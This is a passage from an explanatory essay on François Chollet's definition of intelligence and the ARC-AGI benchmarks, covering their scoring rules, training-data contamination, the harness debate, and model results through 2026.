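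Chen also argues that children learn better than adults, so a definition based on learning efficiency would imply that intelligence declines with age. Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge, but this could make the problem worse. Suppose an adult and a child both absorb every relevant bit the first time they see it, and the adult already knows more about the task. If that knowledge covers part of what Train leaves out, the adult has a lower developer-aware GD and so a lower score, despite learning just as efficiently. Chollet can avoid this result by refusing to compare people with such different knowledge, but then the formula can't be used to measure how intelligence changes over a lifetime.

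When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant, who has his own model of a human ability he calls educability, doubts that any model can match the broad everyday concept of intelligence. He thinks the challenge is to say which important phenomenon a model captures.

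Chollet's best answer is probably the ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks with little information. Gurevich thinks it would be hard to deny that this is at least one manifestation of intelligence. But IQ tests also have evidence behind them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The equivalent for Chollet's measure would be evidence that systems that learn one set of unfamiliar tasks efficiently also learn quite different ones efficiently. The formula can't provide such evidence, since nobody can calculate it, but a test built on the same principles might.

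## How the framework became the ARC tests, and what they show

Chollet published a test of this kind in the same paper as the formula. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, originally had 1,000 puzzles, most of them handmade. In one puzzle, the input grid contains the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off in a new direction. Test-takers have to work out this rule from the demonstrations and produce the whole output grid, including its size.

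Test-takers solve a puzzle only if they get every cell right within three tries, and their score is the share of puzzles they solve. Unlike Chollet's formal measure, this score isn't divided by priors and experience. ARC's design rules are meant to hold the terms of the formula fixed instead of measuring them.

| Term | Rule in the 2019 ARC |
|---|---|
| Developer-aware generalization | Every puzzle has its own rule, and 200 puzzles are private |
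| Experience | 3.3 demonstrations per puzzle on average, and puzzles that developers should find hard to generate in bulk |
| Priors | Puzzles require only Core Knowledge |
| Skill threshold | A completely correct output grid |

Core Knowledge is a theory, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, about what people know at birth or learn in their first few years. ARC assumes that test-takers have four parts of this knowledge. They know that objects hold together, persist when covered, and affect each other by contact. They know that agents pursue goals. They can count, compare and add small quantities, and they understand basic geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet acknowledged that the exact nature of innate knowledge is an open problem, so ARC may not capture it well.

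The rule about priors limits the knowledge a puzzle requires, but a test-taker can still have more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview of the tests, warns that if an AI system has extensive knowledge of a task and people don't, its score measures the developers' cleverness. But you can't tell from the score whether a system has such knowledge.

Generalization difficulty (GD) is not in the table because, as Chollet acknowledged, ARC doesn't quantify it. He proposed testing the formula by estimating each puzzle's difficulty from the performance of many people and checking whether the estimates correlate with an approximation of GD. He expected the approximation to become possible as researchers wrote programs that solve the puzzles. A high correlation would support the formula.

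The check would also need to control for solution length, because puzzles with long solutions are probably harder for people whatever their GD. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds on one from its 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2. The newer puzzles have rules with more steps, so solution length could explain the difference as well as GD could. For the formula to gain much support, GD would have to predict human difficulty better than length alone does.

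### Buying skill a second time

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by the blogger Willison (2024).

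ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format, and scores on it rose in a similar way. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

Some of this skill came from practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training set, and the team that won in 2025 made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. In 2019, Chollet had relied on such puzzles being hard to generate, but this stopped being true once models could write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers.

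Chollet and colleagues found a trace of such exposure in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's color code. So its training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, which is unsurprising because 800 of the original puzzles have been public since 2019. The finding doesn't show how much the exposure helped with private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether the exposure was deliberate.

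Their broader explanation is that current models reason reliably only on subjects their training covered and where they can get feedback on their answers. They think human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. The contrast seems too sharp, since ARC's designers restrict the puzzles to knowledge that almost everyone learned as a small child.

There is also a good case that the models gained general ability. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models". The news site The Decoder described both tests as effectively saturated, but said that this had taken real breakthroughs. As of March 2026, language models that answered without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, even though the public puzzles had been online for years, so exposure to the puzzles was apparently not enough to do well.

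Most likely, models became better at reasoning in general, and practice on similar puzzles raised their ARC scores further. A test in a new format should show more clearly how much each contributed.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of small turn-based games, played on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games still rely on Core Knowledge, though the foundation has added basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, to its list and dropped numbers.

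Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019. A test-taker would ask for new examples of a task, answer them and receive feedback until it could solve them reliably. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. He thought this would measure intelligence, as he defined it, more directly than the grid puzzles did.

To score a level of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needed 100, the formula would give 1%, but on official runs the AI would score nothing because the foundation stops it at five times the human number. Later levels count for more.

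The human baseline comes from testing each game on ten members of the public. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used, then takes the action count of someone near the middle, such as the third of five. It also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. A typical person would fail some games and score below 100%.

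A useless action adds nothing to experience as the formula defines it, because it brings no relevant information, but ARC-AGI-3 counts it the same as a useful one. The score therefore also rewards choosing informative actions. This seems to be an improvement, since exploring well is a large part of learning an unfamiliar game.

The score also leaves out anything that happened before the first action. A model trained on millions of similar games gets the same credit for the same moves as one that had never seen a game, so nothing in the score corresponds to priors. The score doesn't count the computation between moves either, although the foundation publishes the cost of each run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives a cost of about $26,000 for that model's best run on the standard setup, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in the test set, compared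 with the roughly $20 a game that human testers earned.

More reasoning sometimes made a run cheaper. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 because it solved the games in fewer moves.

### How different two games have to be

The foundation wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the test. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a practical way to check whether two games in the test are too similar. They probably are if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. This resembles relative complexity, H(a|b), because both measure how much of one solution is already contained in another.

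But the threshold is more lenient than it looks. Suppose two games each have a 100-line solution, and 90 of the lines are the same. A program that solves both needs those 90 lines plus 10 more for each game, or 110 in total. This is only 45% shorter than the two separate solutions, so the games pass. But someone who already has the first solution needs to write only 10% of the second.

If all the programs are as short as possible, the check can reject only pairs with practically the same solution. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it must be at least as long as the longer of the two separate programs, and therefore at least half their combined length. The programs people write are rarely that short, so the check may reject more pairs in practice.

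The check also gives little information about generalization difficulty (GD) for a particular model, because GD depends on what the system and its developers already have. Comparing two test games doesn't measure how far either is from a model's training data. The foundation tries to handle part of this problem separately by making the private games unlike the public ones.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

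At launch, the best model tested scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score in July as 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The table shows these results with the other figures Faisal reported from the foundation's end-of-year results.

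| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The rise on the standard setup is good evidence that models had learned more than how to solve static grid puzzles, because the format was new and the games in the official test set were private. But the scores can't rule out that companies trained on many similar games between March and September.

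The gap between the setups started an argument about what the scores measure. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the near-perfect September result to the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the opposite case for GPT-5.6 Sol, arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done. That model finished all six levels of one game when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

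In Chollet's terms, a harness adds to a system's priors only if it contains information about the solution. Keeping a model's own reasoning between moves adds no such information, but it prevents forgetting, which the formula already penalizes. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. So the gap of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra probably has little to do with priors supplied by developers, and more to do with what one counts as part of the system. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

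Other harnesses do seem to supply priors. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. By their own measurement, it reached about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Writing and testing rules this way is a sensible way to study any unfamiliar mechanism, but the developers chose it knowing what kind of games the model would face. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without that harness. ARC Prize observed it turning games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. We can't tell from the score whether this came from general training or from practice on games of this kind.

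The foundation originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, arguing that their success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones. Its example is a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. But the foundation says the harness builders had targeted three games, and neither of these was among them. The example therefore seems to show that a harness can work on one new game and fail on another, which is weaker evidence than the foundation suggests.

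### What a high score is evidence for

One can object that ARC measures an aptitude for one class of puzzle. All three versions use colored grids and simple rules, and some narrow systems have done well on the first two. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million adjustable weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4o, which is useful for far more things, scored 5%. A high score from a system built for these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of general ability, like a chess program's rating. A high score is better evidence when it comes from a general-purpose model without special preparation, and the foundation's leaderboard policy is meant to single out such cases.

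In 2019, Chollet listed the open question of whether scores predict anything beyond ARC among the test's weaknesses, and he called his own hopes for what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative". The foundation now points out that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models, which soon became useful for programming. In its 2026 results, it also linked the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests to those behind recent mathematical work. These signs are encouraging, but models were improving at almost everything over this period. Comparing models of the same generation on ARC games and on quite different tasks would provide stronger evidence.

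The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the September result impressive but not proof of general intelligence. He thinks the key unknown is how robustly the model can build symbolic models of new situations. He expects it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Another objection is that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on perception. A person sees a picture, while a model may receive a list of 4,096 color numbers. If the model misreads them, a low score reveals little about how well it learns. The foundation replies that models can perceive the games well enough, citing the Duke harness's score of 97.1%. But that harness let the model run code on earlier frames, and the code may have done some of the perceiving. GPT-6 Astra's results are more convincing because its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%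 with an adapted setup that, according to ARC Prize, changed the model's memory but not its view of the game. Misread grids therefore can't have caused most of the missing points, though they may have mattered more for the weaker models that scored under 1%.

Those launch scores also need careful interpretation because the foundation deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new version should start with low scores. A result under 1% shows that such tasks still exist, but not how common they are among all the things people can learn. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.
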